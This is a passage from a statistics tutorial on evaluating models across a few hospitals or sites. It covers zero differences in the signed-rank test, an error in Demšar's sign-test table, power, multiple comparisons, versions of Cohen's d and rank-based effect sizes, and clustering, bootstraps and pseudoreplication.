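Ties leave the smallest exact p-value unchanged, because a gain at every site is still one sign pattern out of 2^k. They change the larger p-values, because sites with equal ranks produce fewer distinct rank sums.

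A difference of exactly zero has no sign, so it raises the smallest possible p-value. If five of six hospitals gain and the other shows no difference, only five signs can vary and the smallest p-value is 0.0625. SciPy drops zeros by default, as Wilcoxon did, but has an option to split their ranks evenly, as Demšar does. John Pratt's method (1959) ranks the zeros with the other differences and then drops their ranks. According to the R Core Team's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests* (2026), R uses Pratt's method for exact p-values from version 4.6.0 and for approximate ones from 4.7.0.

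How zero differences are handled can decide whether a result is significant. Suppose that, across ten sites, the new model ties with the baseline at two, beats it at six and loses at two, and that the two losses are the smallest of the eight non-zero differences in absolute size. If the zeros are dropped, the losses have ranks 1 and 2, which add up to 3. Of the 256 possible sign patterns, 5 give a loss total of 3 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 5/256 = 0.039.

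Under Pratt's method, the zeros take ranks 1 and 2 and the losses take ranks 3 and 4, so the losses' ranks add up to 7. Seven of the 256 sign patterns give a total of 7 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 14/256 = 0.055. The result is significant with SciPy's defaults but not with R 4.6.0's. It is also not significant under Demšar's method, because the rank sum of 8.5 is above the critical value of 8.

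Software can also miss ties because computers store most decimals inexactly. Two gains of 0.05 may differ in the seventeenth decimal place and get different ranks. In an example with four pairs of scores, SciPy gives a one-sided p-value of 0.5625 if the user enters the two columns of scores and 0.5 if they enter the differences. Its documentation advises calculating the differences first and rounding away this error. The development version of R now does this by default, ranking differences to seven significant digits and treating almost-zero values as zeros (R Project, 2026). Rounding to seven digits removes the storage error without creating the ties that rounding AUCs to two decimals would.

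### An error in Demšar's sign-test table

The sign test has the same smallest p-value as the signed-rank test, because both give their strongest result when every difference has the same sign. The exact two-sided p-value for w wins at k sites, with w more than half of k, is twice the binomial probability of at least that many wins:

p = 2 × [C(k, w) + C(k, w + 1) + … + C(k, k)] / 2^k

C(k, w) is the number of ways to choose w sites out of k. Demšar printed a table of the number of wins needed for significance with 5 to 25 data sets and labelled it two-tailed. Several entries fail the formula:

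| Entry at the 0.05 level | Patterns with at least that many wins | Exact two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 wins of 5 | 1 of 32 | 0.0625 |
| 7 wins of 8 | 9 of 256 | 0.070 |
| 11 wins of 14 | 470 of 16,384 | 0.057 |

Ten of the 21 entries at the 0.05 level in Demšar's table have a two-sided p-value above 0.05. The highest is 0.096, for 13 wins of 18. The thresholds fit a one-tailed test, which puts the whole 5% on the side of the new model. Addison-Wesley's *Critical Values for the Sign Test*, a standard textbook table, has the same thresholds in its one-tailed 0.05 column, except that Demšar's table requires one more win at 23 and 24 data sets. The textbook's two-tailed column requires 8 wins of 8 and 12 of 14, and by that column even 5 wins of 5 are not significant.

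The error explains why Demšar called 11 wins of 14 significant in the C4.5 example. His signed-rank result for the same data still holds, because its critical value, 21, is correct. Researchers should use the binomial formula instead of the sign-test table, or treat the table's thresholds as one-tailed and fix the direction in advance.

### Power with five, six and seven sites

With five sites, the signed-rank test has no power at the two-sided 0.05 level, however good the new model is. GraphPad uses this to show that very small samples are an exception to the common claim that rank tests are nearly as powerful as t-tests on normal data.

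With six sites, the result is significant only if all the differences have the same sign, so a single small loss, like the one at hospital E, prevents significance. If the new model has a 90% chance of scoring higher at each hospital, the chance that it does so at all six is 0.9⁶, or 53%. With a 95% chance at each hospital, it is 74%.

For the t-test, power depends on the size of the differences as well as their signs. If the differences are normally distributed, a 90% chance of a gain corresponds to a mean gain of 1.28 standard deviations of the differences. The two tests then have approximately the following power:

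| Sites | Signed-rank test | Paired t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 58% |
| 6 | 53% | 71% |
| 7 | 77% | 81% |

A seventh site helps the signed-rank test so much because the result can then be significant even if the model loses at one site, as long as that loss is the smallest or second smallest difference in absolute value.

Much of the difference in power between the two tests at six sites comes from the threshold. The signed-rank test cannot produce a p-value between 0.031 and 0.0625, so at six sites it rejects a true null hypothesis only 3.1% of the time, while the t-test does so 5% of the time. A t-test with a 3.1% threshold would have a power of about 60%, so the assumption of normality accounts for only about seven of the 18 points of difference.

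Krzywinski and Altman (2014) found something similar in *Nonparametric tests* for unpaired samples of five, where the rank test's false-positive rate was 3.2%. When they held the t-test to the same rate, it had slightly more power than the rank test on continuous data. On scores rounded to whole numbers, the rank test had slightly more power, at 43% against 39%.

With five sites, the t-test's result depends much more on normality. The five hospitals other than E all show gains, and for these the t-test gives p = 0.035 while the signed-rank test gives 0.0625. If the five gains were 0.019, 0.020, 0.020, 0.021 and 0.021, the t-test's p-value would be below one in a million, but the signed-rank p-value would still be 0.0625. The difference comes from the t-test's assumption that the distribution is normal, including in its tails, which five values can't confirm.

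De Winter (2013), in *Using the Student’s t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, simulated the t-test with two to five observations, drawing 100,000 samples in each setting. With five normally distributed values, its power was 40% when the true mean was one standard deviation from zero and 91% when it was two. With three values, power fell to 18% and 47%. The false-positive rate stayed at about 5%, and de Winter concluded that there is no objection in principle to using a t-test on as few as two observations.

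That conclusion is too optimistic for paired differences between models. A paired t-test is a one-sample test on the differences, and de Winter's one-sample test gave false positives in 15% of samples of three from a strongly skewed distribution, and still in 14% with 15 observations. The two-sample test had a rate of only 3.4% on skewed data, because subtracting one sample mean from another cancels much of the skew. Skew may cancel similarly when two models fail in the same way at the same hospitals, but not when one model fails badly at a few hospitals.

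De Winter also quotes the opposite advice from the psychologist Sidney Siegel, who wrote in 1957 that researchers with samples as small as six must use a non-parametric test unless they know the exact shape of the distribution. With five sites, the signed-rank test can never produce a two-sided p-value below 0.05. The t-test can, but the researcher then has to justify assuming normality with outside evidence, such as earlier comparisons of similar models. From seven sites on, the signed-rank test has only slightly less power than the t-test and makes a weaker assumption.

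### Several comparisons

A study that compares the new model with three baselines, or on three metrics, has three chances of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so each of the three p-values must be at or below 0.0167. The smallest exact p-value halves with each extra site, so each doubling of the number of comparisons requires one more site:

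| Comparisons | Threshold for each | Fewest sites | Smallest p-value with that many sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.0167 | 7 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 8 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 9 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 10 | 0.002 |

Krzywinski and Altman give the equivalent warning for unpaired samples. With samples of six and four, the smallest two-sided p-value is 0.01, so no result can stay significant after a correction for six comparisons. The t-test has no such limit, because its statistic can take any value.

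Holm's procedure doesn't lower these minimums, because it compares the smallest p-value with the same threshold as Bonferroni does. With six sites, even if the new model beat all three baselines at every hospital, the smallest corrected p-value would be 0.094, so no result would be significant.

The table gives the fewest sites that make significance possible. A study with only that many sites has low power because the new model must win at every one. If the new model has a 90% chance of a gain at each site, the chance of significance in any single comparison is 48% with three comparisons at seven sites, 43% with five at eight sites and 39% with ten at nine sites. The normal approximation makes significance even harder to reach. When the new model wins at all seven sites, the approximate p-value is 0.018, which misses the threshold of 0.0167 that the exact p-value meets.

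A researcher with few sites can do better by making fewer comparisons. They can name a single main comparison in advance and report the others as exploratory. Or they can fix an order in advance and test each comparison at the full 0.05 level, stopping at the first that isn't significant. With six sites, several results can then be significant, but a loss at one site in the first comparison rules them all out.

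### One-sided tests

The smallest p-value of a one-sided test is 1 / 2^k, half the two-sided minimum. With five sites it is 0.031, so a one-sided test can be significant with one site fewer than a two-sided test. If the new model has a 90% chance of a gain at each of five sites, the one-sided test has 59% power, compared with zero for the two-sided test.

A one-sided test is legitimate if the direction was fixed before anyone saw the scores and the decision depends only on whether the new model is better. A hospital that will keep its baseline unless the new model is better loses little by not testing for harm, because it would do the same thing whether the new model was equivalent or worse. The case for a one-sided test is weaker for a researcher who wants to publish a general comparison, because readers would also want to know if the new model were worse.

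The direction must be recorded before anyone sees the scores, for example in a registered protocol or a dated analysis plan. At six sites, the one-sided test rejects when the losses have a rank sum of 2 or less, which happens in 3 of the 64 sign patterns, or 4.7%. A researcher who picks the direction after seeing the scores will reject for 6 of the 64, or 9.4%, almost twice the stated 5% level.

Even a properly planned one-sided test helps only partly. It needs one site fewer than a two-sided test at every level of correction, so three comparisons need six sites instead of seven. But five gains out of five are equally probable under the null hypothesis whichever test the researcher chose, and readers who expect two-sided tests will double the p-value to 0.0625. Regulators of drug trials usually require a one-sided p-value of 0.025 or less, equivalent to a two-sided 0.05, and five sites are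 too few to reach it.

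## How Cohen's d and other effect sizes are calculated and read

A p-value does not measure how large a gain is, so researchers often report an effect size too, and many use Cohen's d. For the six invented hospitals, Cohen's d is 1.02, 0.26 or 0.14, depending on the formula. Researchers usually call an effect small from 0.2, medium from 0.5 and large from 0.8, so the same six differences can count as large, small or less than small.

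### The versions of Cohen's d

The psychologist Jacob Cohen defined d for two separate groups as the difference between their means divided by the standard deviation the groups share. He wanted a "pure number" that did not depend on the unit of measurement, according to *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019). With paired scores, the mean difference can be divided by any of several standard deviations. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, objected that researchers call all the results Cohen's d, and *A Bayesian Approach to Estimating Effect Sizes in Educational Research* (2025) makes the same objection.

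| Version | How to calculate it | Six hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| d_z | Mean difference / standard deviation of the paired differences (0.020) | 1.02 |
| d_av | Mean difference / typical standard deviation of the scores (0.081) | 0.26 |
| Glass's Δ | Mean difference / standard deviation of the baseline's scores (0.089) | 0.23 |
| d_rm | d_z × √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the two models' scores | 0.14 |

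The standard deviation used in d_av is the square root of the average of the two variances. With paired data this equals the pooled standard deviation, so a d_s or "pooled" d reported for paired scores is the same as d_av.

The paired t statistic gives d_z directly:

d_z = t / √k = 2.50 / √6 = 1.02

Readers can therefore calculate d_z for any paper that reports a paired t-test and the number of sites.

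The formula for d_rm is meant to put d_z on the same scale as d_av by removing the effect of the correlation. It works if both models' scores have the same standard deviation. At the six hospitals, the new model's scores are less spread out than the baseline's because the weaker hospitals mostly gained more. The formula then implies a shared standard deviation of 0.143, much larger than either model's, so d_rm is about half of d_av. Lakens notes that statisticians don't generally recommend d_rm.

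The formula is also easy to get wrong. Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau (2018) printed it with a division instead of a multiplication in *A review of effect sizes and their confidence intervals, Part I*, which would give 7.2 for the six hospitals. They corrected it in *Corrigendum to "A review of effect sizes and their confidence intervals"* (2019).

### What d_z and d_av measure

The value of d_z shows how consistent the gain is across sites. If the differences are normally distributed, a d_z of 1.02 means the new model scores higher at about 85% of sites, which matches the earlier estimate that it would score lower at about 15%. Lakens finds this kind of probability easier to understand than d.

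Cohen's d_av divides the gain by the spread of scores between hospitals. A value of 0.26 means that switching models changes a hospital's AUC by about a quarter of the typical distance between a hospital's AUC and the average.

If every gain were ten times smaller, d_z would still be 1.02, while d_av would fall to about 0.02. When the two models' scores are equally spread out, d_z equals d_av divided by √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between their scores. So d_z is farther from zero than d_av if r is above 0.5, and closer if r is below 0.5. Both cases occur in *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026), which had only four participants test an AI system that helps people write prompts. For the completeness of the prompts, d_av was 9.69 and d_z was 5.38, so the participants' scores with and without the system must have been negatively correlated. For workload, d_av was −2.60 and d_z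 was −3.95.

Both numbers depend on more than the two models. Sampling error at each hospital adds to the spread of the differences and so reduces d_z. If the standard error at each of the six hospitals is 0.015, as assumed earlier, the true differences vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of about 0.014. With unlimited patients at each hospital and the same mean gain, d_z would rise from 1.02 to about 1.5.

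The choice of hospitals affects d_av in a similar way. A study of hospitals with similar baseline scores will have a higher d_av than a study of hospitals with very different scores, even if the model gains the same amount in both.

Lakens describes two views on which version to prefer. Some statisticians want an effect size that doesn't depend on the study design, so that paired studies can be compared with studies of separate groups, and they regard d_z as an overestimate. Others consider differences between individuals irrelevant to the hypothesis and prefer an effect size that agrees with the paired test. Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau recommend the pooled standard deviation for both designs. *A Bayesian Approach to Estimating Effect Sizes in Educational Research* proposes reporting both versions for paired data.

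For models scored at the same hospitals, d_z comes closer to answering what most readers want to know, whether the gain recurs from site to site. It is also needed for planning a study, because programs that calculate power for paired tests take d_z as input. But a reader who expects d_av will think a d_z of 1.02 means a much larger gain than it does, so a paper needs to name the version it reports.

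### Small samples and the interval for d_z

The standard deviation of a few differences is sometimes much too small by chance, which makes d_z very large. Standard deviations that are too large reduce d_z by less, so d_z is too high on average. If the true d_z were 1, estimates from six sites with normally distributed differences would average about 1.19.

The statistician Larry Hedges derived a factor that removes this bias. With ν degrees of freedom, it is approximately

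J = 1 − 3 / (4ν − 1)

For d_z, ν is k − 1. The exact correction factor is 0.72 for four sites, 0.84 for six and 0.97 for 25. The corrected d_z for the six hospitals is 1.02 × 0.84 = 0.86. Many papers call the corrected value Hedges' g, though some use that name for the uncorrected value.

Statisticians disagree about the degrees of freedom for d_av. Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau used 2(k − 1) for paired designs, and Fitts discussed that choice in *Commentary on "A review of effect sizes and their confidence intervals"*. If the two columns of scores were uncorrelated, the twelve scores at the six hospitals would give ten degrees of freedom. Their correlation is 0.99, so the second column adds almost no information about the spread, and the effective number, 2(k − 1) / (1 + r²), is about 5. The corrected d_av is therefore 0.22, compared with 0.24 for ten degrees of freedom.

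The correction makes d_z right on average but no more precise. The 95% confidence interval for d_z comes from the noncentral t distribution, which t follows when the true gain is not zero. The lower end is the true d_z at which 2.5% of studies would give a t of 2.50 or more, and the upper end is the true d_z at which 2.5% would give a t of 2.50 or less. For the six hospitals, the interval runs from −0.02 to 2.00. Like the t interval for the mean, it includes zero whenever the two-sided t-test gives a p-value above 0.05.

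*Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026), a paper on how robots map their surroundings, uses a shortcut that approximates the variance of d_z as 1/k + d_z² / (2(k − 1)), and checks it against the exact method. The interval extends on each side of d_z by the usual t multiplier times the standard error, which is the square root of that variance. For the six hospitals, the shortcut gives −0.32 to 2.36, which is much too wide.

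In simulations with normal data, Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau found that noncentral confidence intervals were better than ordinary ones, especially in small samples, but that there was no difference above 24 pairs. Their review showed the results of one noncentral method incorrectly. They judged that method more favourably in *Erratum to Appendix C of "A review of effect sizes"* (2020).

An interval this wide makes d_z a poor basis for planning the next study. A two-sided t-test needs 10 sites for 80% power if the true d_z is 1.02, and 13 if it is 0.86. If the true value is near the lower end of the interval, no realistic number of sites would be enough. *Asking Questions the Right Way* does not use its own effect sizes to plan a follow-up, because they are biased upward.

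### Effect sizes based on ranks

Researchers who use the signed-rank test often want an effect size that also uses ranks. The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation is the difference between the two rank sums, divided by their total:

(R+ − R−) / (R+ + R−) = (20 − 1) / 21 = 0.90

The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation runs from −1, when the new model loses at every site, to 1, when it wins at every site. R+ counts the pairs of sites whose average difference is positive, so a value of 0.90 means that 95% of pairs show an average gain and 5% an average loss.

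The other common measure divides the test's z statistic by the square root of the number of pairs:

r = Z / √n = 1.99 / √6 = 0.81

This r is not the correlation between the two models' scores. Its value depends on the software and the researcher's conventions. With the continuity correction, r for the six hospitals is 0.77. Calculating it from the exact p-value gives 0.76. Some researchers take n to be all twelve scores instead of the six pairs, which gives 0.57.

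If every site improves, the rank-biserial correlation is always 1, and without ties r is always √(3(k + 1) / (2(2k + 1))), where k is the number of sites. This is 0.90 for five or six sites and falls towards 0.87 as the number of sites grows. Five hospitals with gains between 0.0001 and 0.0005 therefore get the same values, 1 and 0.90, as five with gains between 0.1 and 0.5. Both measures describe how consistently the model improves on the baseline, but their names and the label "large" can mislead readers into thinking they describe the size of the gains.

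Effect sizes are also often large by chance when there are few sites. Many researchers call an r of 0.5 or more large. If two models were equivalent, about 22% of six-site studies would still produce an r of at least 0.5 in either direction, and about 11% would produce a d_z of at least 0.8.

### Why Cliff's delta ignores the pairing

Cliff's delta also uses only the order of scores, but it is meant for independent groups. It compares every score in one group with every score in the other, subtracts the number of losses from the number of wins, and divides by the number of comparisons. The six hospitals give 36 comparisons between a new-model score and a baseline score. The new model wins 22 and loses 14, so Cliff's delta is 8/36 = 0.22.

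Most of these comparisons are between different hospitals. For example, the new model's 0.736 at hospital B counts as a loss to the baseline's 0.905 at hospital C, but only because C's patients are easier to classify. Shuffling the hospital labels in one column would destroy the pairing but leave Cliff's delta unchanged. If the new model gained 0.001 at every hospital, Cliff's delta would be 1/6, and with 25 sites a gain like that could give a value as low as 0.04.

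*Reducing False Negatives in AI-Based Breast Histopathology* (Stanescu and Stoica Spahiu, 2026) reports Cliff's delta for paired data. The study compared retraining only the last layers with retraining the whole network in models that detect cancer in microscope images, using three model designs at four magnifications. Across the 12 pairs of F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and sensitivity), the signed-rank test gave p = 0.0049 in favour of retraining the whole network. Cliff's delta was −0.333, which Stanescu and Stoica Spahiu described as small to moderate. An exact p-value of 0.0049 with 12 untied pairs means that the smaller rank sum was 5 out of 78, so the rank-biserial correlation was 0.87 in absolute value.

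The cut-offs 0.147, 0.33 and 0.474 for Cliff's delta are Cohen's thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 converted to the share of non-overlap between two normal distributions whose means are that many standard deviations apart.

### Working out which version a paper used

Papers that report "Cohen's d" often leave out the formula, but readers may be able to work it out from the other numbers. In the federated study with 25 donation centres, Zhang and colleagues reported a d of 1.28 for a mean AUC gain of 0.027. The standard deviation of the AUC across centres was 0.029 when each centre trained alone and 0.020 with federated training. These figures give a d_av of about 1.08, or at most 1.13 after allowing for rounding, which is below the reported 1.28.

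The confidence interval for the gain, 0.019 to 0.036, implies a standard deviation of about 0.021 for the differences. This gives a d_z between 1.25 and 1.31, depending on whether the interval uses the t or the normal multiplier, so 1.28 is almost certainly d_z. Hedges' correction reduces it to 1.24, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.8.

The Wilcoxon statistic in the same study was 3. Only one centre did worse, so its difference must have been the third smallest of the 25 in absolute size. The other centres' ranks sum to 322, so the rank-biserial correlation is (322 − 3) / 325 = 0.98. The centre that did worse had the highest AUC when training alone, 0.898, and centres that scored lower alone tended to gain more (a correlation of −0.74).

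The mean gain at the donation centres is only about a third larger than at the six invented hospitals, but d_av is four times as large, 1.08 against 0.26. This is mostly because the donation centres resemble one another much more than the hospitals do.

*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) reports two effect sizes that seem to contradict each other. The paper proposes a new measure of text similarity and compares it with the standard one on 77 combinations of 11 language models and seven data sets. The average score, which measures agreement with human judgement on a scale up to 100, rose from 65.83 with the standard measure to 66.12 with the new one. Ai labelled the effect negligible by Cohen's d (0.027) and large by r (0.835).

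Ai correctly attributes the gap to the gain being small compared with the variation between models but consistent across comparisons. But most of the gap comes from the choice of denominator, not from the difference between parametric and rank-based methods. The 0.027 is d_av, which divides the mean difference of 0.292 by the standard deviation of the scores across combinations, about 11 points. Dividing by the standard deviation of the differences, 0.356, gives a d_z of 0.82, which is also large.

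The value of r also depends on how the software treats the five ties. The published 0.835 matches Pratt's method with all 77 pairs, while dropping the ties gives 0.81 with n = 77 and 0.84 with n = 72. Ai read the large r as a sign of "substantial practical significance", but r is calculated from ranks, so it can't show whether a rise of 0.3 points is useful in practice.

### Why Cohen's thresholds transfer poorly

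Cohen proposed his thresholds for the behavioural sciences. According to Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau, he described an effect of 0.5 as visible to the naked eye of a careful observer. Both they and Lakens warn against applying the thresholds rigidly. Lakens calls them arbitrary and sees a reason to use them only when a finding is too new to compare with anything in the literature. Other fields have their own thresholds. *Current Research and Statistical Practices in Sport Science* lists one set for sport science in general and another for resistance training.

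Cohen's thresholds suit measurements of people, who vary widely. Two models scored on the same patients produce differences with very little spread, so d_z can be huge even when the gain is tiny. The robot-mapping study reported values from 4.6 to 14.9 and attributed them to tiny standard deviations, between 0.0001 and 0.012, rather than large differences. As a simulation becomes more deterministic, d_z grows without limit.

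A "medium" effect can be trivial. In *Pepti-Agent* (Chen, Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani, 2026), an AI agent refined 300 candidate peptides, short chains of amino acids that might become drugs. The average predicted probability that a peptide is soluble rose from 0.717 to 0.724, which the paper reports as a medium effect (d_z = 0.55). Only 2 of the 300 had failed any of the three required properties before refinement.

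Ranking results by d_z can also reverse the order of the gains. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *VeriX-Anon*, compared two ways of anonymising data by the F1 score of a model trained on the result, at 11 privacy settings for each of seven data sets. They called the advantage on census data "practically substantial" because d was 1.96, and the published scores show that this d is d_z. The data set with the highest d, 5.64, had an F1 gain of 0.140, which was smaller than the gain on the census data. Another data set had a gain of 0.362 and a d of 4.34.

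### Raw differences and clinical consequences

Cohen wanted a unit-free number because many psychological scales have arbitrary units. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* points out that the raw difference is already meaningful when a scale is widely understood, such as metres or kilograms. A difference in AUC is also meaningful, because it can be read as the number of extra pairs ranked correctly per hundred. Dividing it by a standard deviation loses this meaning and gives a number that depends on which hospitals took part and how many patients each had.

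The main argument for standardising is that it allows comparison across metrics. A meta-analysis that combines studies reporting AUC with studies reporting accuracy needs a common scale. Even then, each study can report the raw figures and leave the conversion to the meta-analyst.

Lakens advises researchers to compare an effect with others in the literature and, if possible, to explain its practical consequences. A d of 0.1 can matter a great deal if it represents a reliable fall in suicides. For a diagnostic model, the consequences are missed cases and false alarms, and their numbers also depend on the risk threshold above which the hospital acts.

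The breast histopathology study shows how much that threshold matters. Stanescu and Stoica Spahiu lowered one adapted model's threshold from 0.5 to a value chosen on separate validation patients. The share of malignant images it missed fell from 19.4% to 2.6%, but false alarms increased. The AUC did not change, because it depends only on the order of the risk scores. The model with the highest average AUC in the study, 0.849, did not miss the fewest cancers.

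A researcher with a few sites can report all of this in one line and a small table. The line would give the mean gain with its interval, the standard deviation of the differences and the number of sites that gained, such as "mean gain 0.021 (−0.001 to 0.042), SD of differences 0.020, gains at five of six sites". The table would list each site's two scores, with missed cases and false alarms at the threshold the hospital would use. Readers can then calculate d_z, d_av or a rank-based measure and know which one they have.

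## Whether sites, patients or repeated runs are the observations

In "gains at five of six sites", the observations are hospitals. An analyst could instead count patients, which would give 1,800 observations if each hospital supplied 300. If the researchers trained both models three times at each hospital, the analyst could also count the 18 pairs of scores. Each choice gives a different standard error and p-value, so the analyst has to decide whether the study sampled hospitals, patients or training runs.

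### These hospitals, or hospitals like them

Suppose again that the standard error of the difference is 0.015 at each of the six invented hospitals. Treating the hospitals as fixed allows only for chance in which patients turned up, so the standard error of the mean gain is 0.015 / √6 = 0.006 and the 95% interval is 0.009 to 0.033. If the hospitals are instead a sample, the t interval applies, and it runs from −0.001 to 0.042. Both intervals are correct, but the narrower one is for the average gain at hospitals A to F, and the wider one is for the average gain over the population of hospitals they represent.

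*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) describes the same choice for text classifiers, with people in place of hospitals, because one person often writes several of the texts. If the classifier will be used only on texts by the people in the data set, their quirks are part of the task. If it will be used on texts by new people, the analysis has to treat the people in the data set as a sample.

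The best argument for treating hospitals as fixed is that they rarely join a study at random, so a confidence interval for the average of "hospitals like these" assumes random sampling that usually didn't happen. Patients are closer to a real sample, because next year's patients at hospital A will probably resemble this year's.

Treating sites as the observations can also discard strong evidence. Suppose the new model scored 0.05 higher than the baseline at each of three hospitals with 10,000 patients each. Each gain would be about 19 standard errors from zero, so the model would clearly be better at those three hospitals. Yet a two-sided signed-rank test across the sites could not give a p-value below 0.25.

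Those who treat sites as the observations reply that few papers limit their claims to the hospitals they studied. A paper reporting a better sepsis model is meant for readers at other hospitals, and for them the variation between hospitals is a large part of the uncertainty. Non-random recruitment is a poor reason to ignore that variation. Hospitals that volunteer for research tend to resemble one another, so the spread among them probably understates the spread among hospitals in general. The t interval across sites may therefore be too narrow, and an interval that leaves out the spread between sites is narrower still.

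Large numbers of patients can hide this problem. If the earlier example had only hospitals A, B and C, with 7,500 patients each, the standard error at each hospital would fall to about 0.003, and the interval for the average gain at these three would be 0.017 to 0.024. The t interval across the three hospitals would still be −0.015 to 0.057, and the prediction interval from a random-effects model for the gain at a fourth hospital would be −0.19 to 0.23. The 22,500 patients would give very precise estimates of the three gains, but there would still be only three gains from which to judge how much hospitals differ.

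The choice of interval should therefore depend on where the model will be used. A hospital network can report the fixed-site interval for decisions about its own sites. A paper that recommends the model for other sites needs the interval across sites, and can report both if it labels them.

### What extra patients are worth

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information grouped observations lose, the design effect. It is the variance of an average from grouped data divided by the variance from the same number of independent observations. Anglin takes it from the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. For groups (clusters) of equal size, it is approximately

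design effect = 1 + ICC × (cluster size − 1)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of total variance that lies between clusters. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

For the six hospitals, the earlier estimate of the variance in true gain between hospitals was 0.000186. If the AUC difference behaves roughly like an average over patients, a standard error of 0.015 from 300 patients implies a variance of about 0.0675 per patient. The ICC is therefore 0.000186 / (0.000186 + 0.0675) = 0.00275, which looks small enough to ignore.

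With 300 patients per hospital, the design effect is 1 + 0.00275 × 299 = 1.8, so the 1,800 patients are equivalent to about 990 independent ones. With 3,000 patients per hospital, the design effect is 9.2, and the 18,000 patients are equivalent to about 1,950. Ten times as many patients only double the effective sample size. The effective sample size can't exceed 6 / 0.00275, or about 2,200, however many patients the six hospitals add.

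Even the effective sample size is too large when there are few clusters, for the same reason that a t interval is wider than a normal one. Anglin therefore multiplies it by (1.96 / t)², where t is the t interval's multiplier for that number of clusters. This leaves 88% of the effective sample size with 20 clusters, 58% with six and 21% with three, regardless of the number of patients.

### Which units to resample

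Bootstrapping requires the same choice. Resampling patients within each hospital while keeping the hospitals fixed measures only the uncertainty from patients. The cluster bootstrap draws hospitals with replacement and keeps all the patients from each one. The hierarchical bootstrap draws hospitals the same way, then draws patients with replacement within each.

The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the six hospitals:

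| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Resample patients, hospitals fixed | 0.009 to 0.033 |
| Cluster bootstrap | 0.006 to 0.036 |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | 0.002 to 0.040 |
| t interval across hospitals | −0.001 to 0.042 |

The cluster bootstrap interval is the percentile interval from the earlier comparison of methods, and is too narrow for the reasons given there. The hierarchical interval is wider because it includes the error from sampling patients twice. The six observed gains already differ partly because each hospital had a limited number of patients, and resampling the patients adds that error again. If every hospital had unlimited patients, the two bootstraps would give the same interval.

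### Anglin's simulations

Anglin tested these methods on an artificial population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The classifier's probability of labelling a text correctly varied from person to person, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives an ICC of about 0.1. Anglin drew 1,000 samples at each sample size, ranging from 5 to 50 people with about 3 or 30 texts each, and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true accuracy.

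Ignoring the grouping did the most harm with 30 texts per person. An Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two imaginary successes and two failures before applying the usual formula for a proportion, contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. This is close to what we would expect from the design effect of 1 + 0.1 × 29 = 3.9. The standard error should be about twice as large as the formula assumes, and a normal interval of half the proper width has about 68% coverage.

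With 20 people and about 30 texts per person, the methods that allow for grouping had the following coverage. Both bootstraps include a small correction from Anglin, which adds an imaginary person with one correct and one incorrect text to keep the intervals from becoming erratic when accuracy is close to 1.

| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Agresti–Coull, effective sample size | 93.0% |
| Agresti–Coull, effective sample size and degrees of freedom from people | 94.7% |
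| Cluster bootstrap | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | 94.7% |

Without the imaginary person, the cluster bootstrap never reached 95% coverage, and with fewer than 20 people it stayed below 90%.

The hierarchical bootstrap may have done well partly by luck. With 20 people, a percentile interval is about 9% too narrow. With 30 texts per person, counting the sampling error twice widens it by about 10%, so the two faults roughly cancel. They would not cancel in the same way for other numbers of people and texts.

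With about three texts per person, the sampling error within each person is much larger, so counting it twice has a much larger effect. The hierarchical bootstrap's coverage was consistently above 95%, so its intervals were wider than necessary, while the corrected cluster bootstrap stayed close to 95%. A bootstrap that ignored which texts came from the same person averaged about 92% coverage.

Anglin recommends the corrected cluster bootstrap when each person supplies only a few texts. For larger clusters, Anglin prefers the formula with both adjustments, or the corrected hierarchical bootstrap if the metric, like F1, has no simple formula.

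These simulations used one accuracy and one ICC, and they concern a single classifier's accuracy rather than the difference between two models. Differences between models often have a smaller ICC, because the same people or hospitals are difficult for both models. But a hospital often contributes thousands of patients rather than 30 texts, and the design effect grows with cluster size.

In another simulation relevant to the dispute over fixed sites, Anglin drew 1,200 texts at random from a whole population instead of choosing people first, which gave about 2.6 texts per person. Intervals that ignored the grouping of texts by person had about 95% coverage and needed no adjustment, because Anglin had not sampled the groups. The same applies to a health system that draws patients at random from all its hospitals.

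In a study of new sites, adding clusters improves precision more than making each cluster larger. With an ICC of 0.1 and an accuracy of 0.9, Anglin calculates that 400 texts give an interval of ±0.043 if they come from 40 people with 10 texts each, and ±0.093 if they come from eight people with 50 texts each.

### Repeated runs counted as sites

Training a neural network starts from random weights and uses the training data in random order. Researchers therefore often repeat the training with several seeds, the numbers that start the random process. Counting these repeats as if they were separate sites is called pseudoreplication.

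Suppose a new model beats the baseline at all five sites in a study. The signed-rank test gives p = 0.0625. Now suppose the researchers train with three seeds per site and the new model wins every time. If they enter the results as 15 independent pairs, the test gives p = 2/2¹⁵ ≈ 0.00006, which is about a thousand times smaller, even though the study still has only five sites.

The test assumes that each of the 15 differences could independently have gone the other way. If the gain at a site depends mainly on its patients, the differences for its three seeds will have the same sign, so only five of the 15 signs are independent. When the three seeds at each site agree closely, a signed-rank test at the 0.05 level would reject a true null hypothesis in 10 of the 32 possible patterns of site signs, or 31% of the time. With ten seeds per site, the rate would be 56%.

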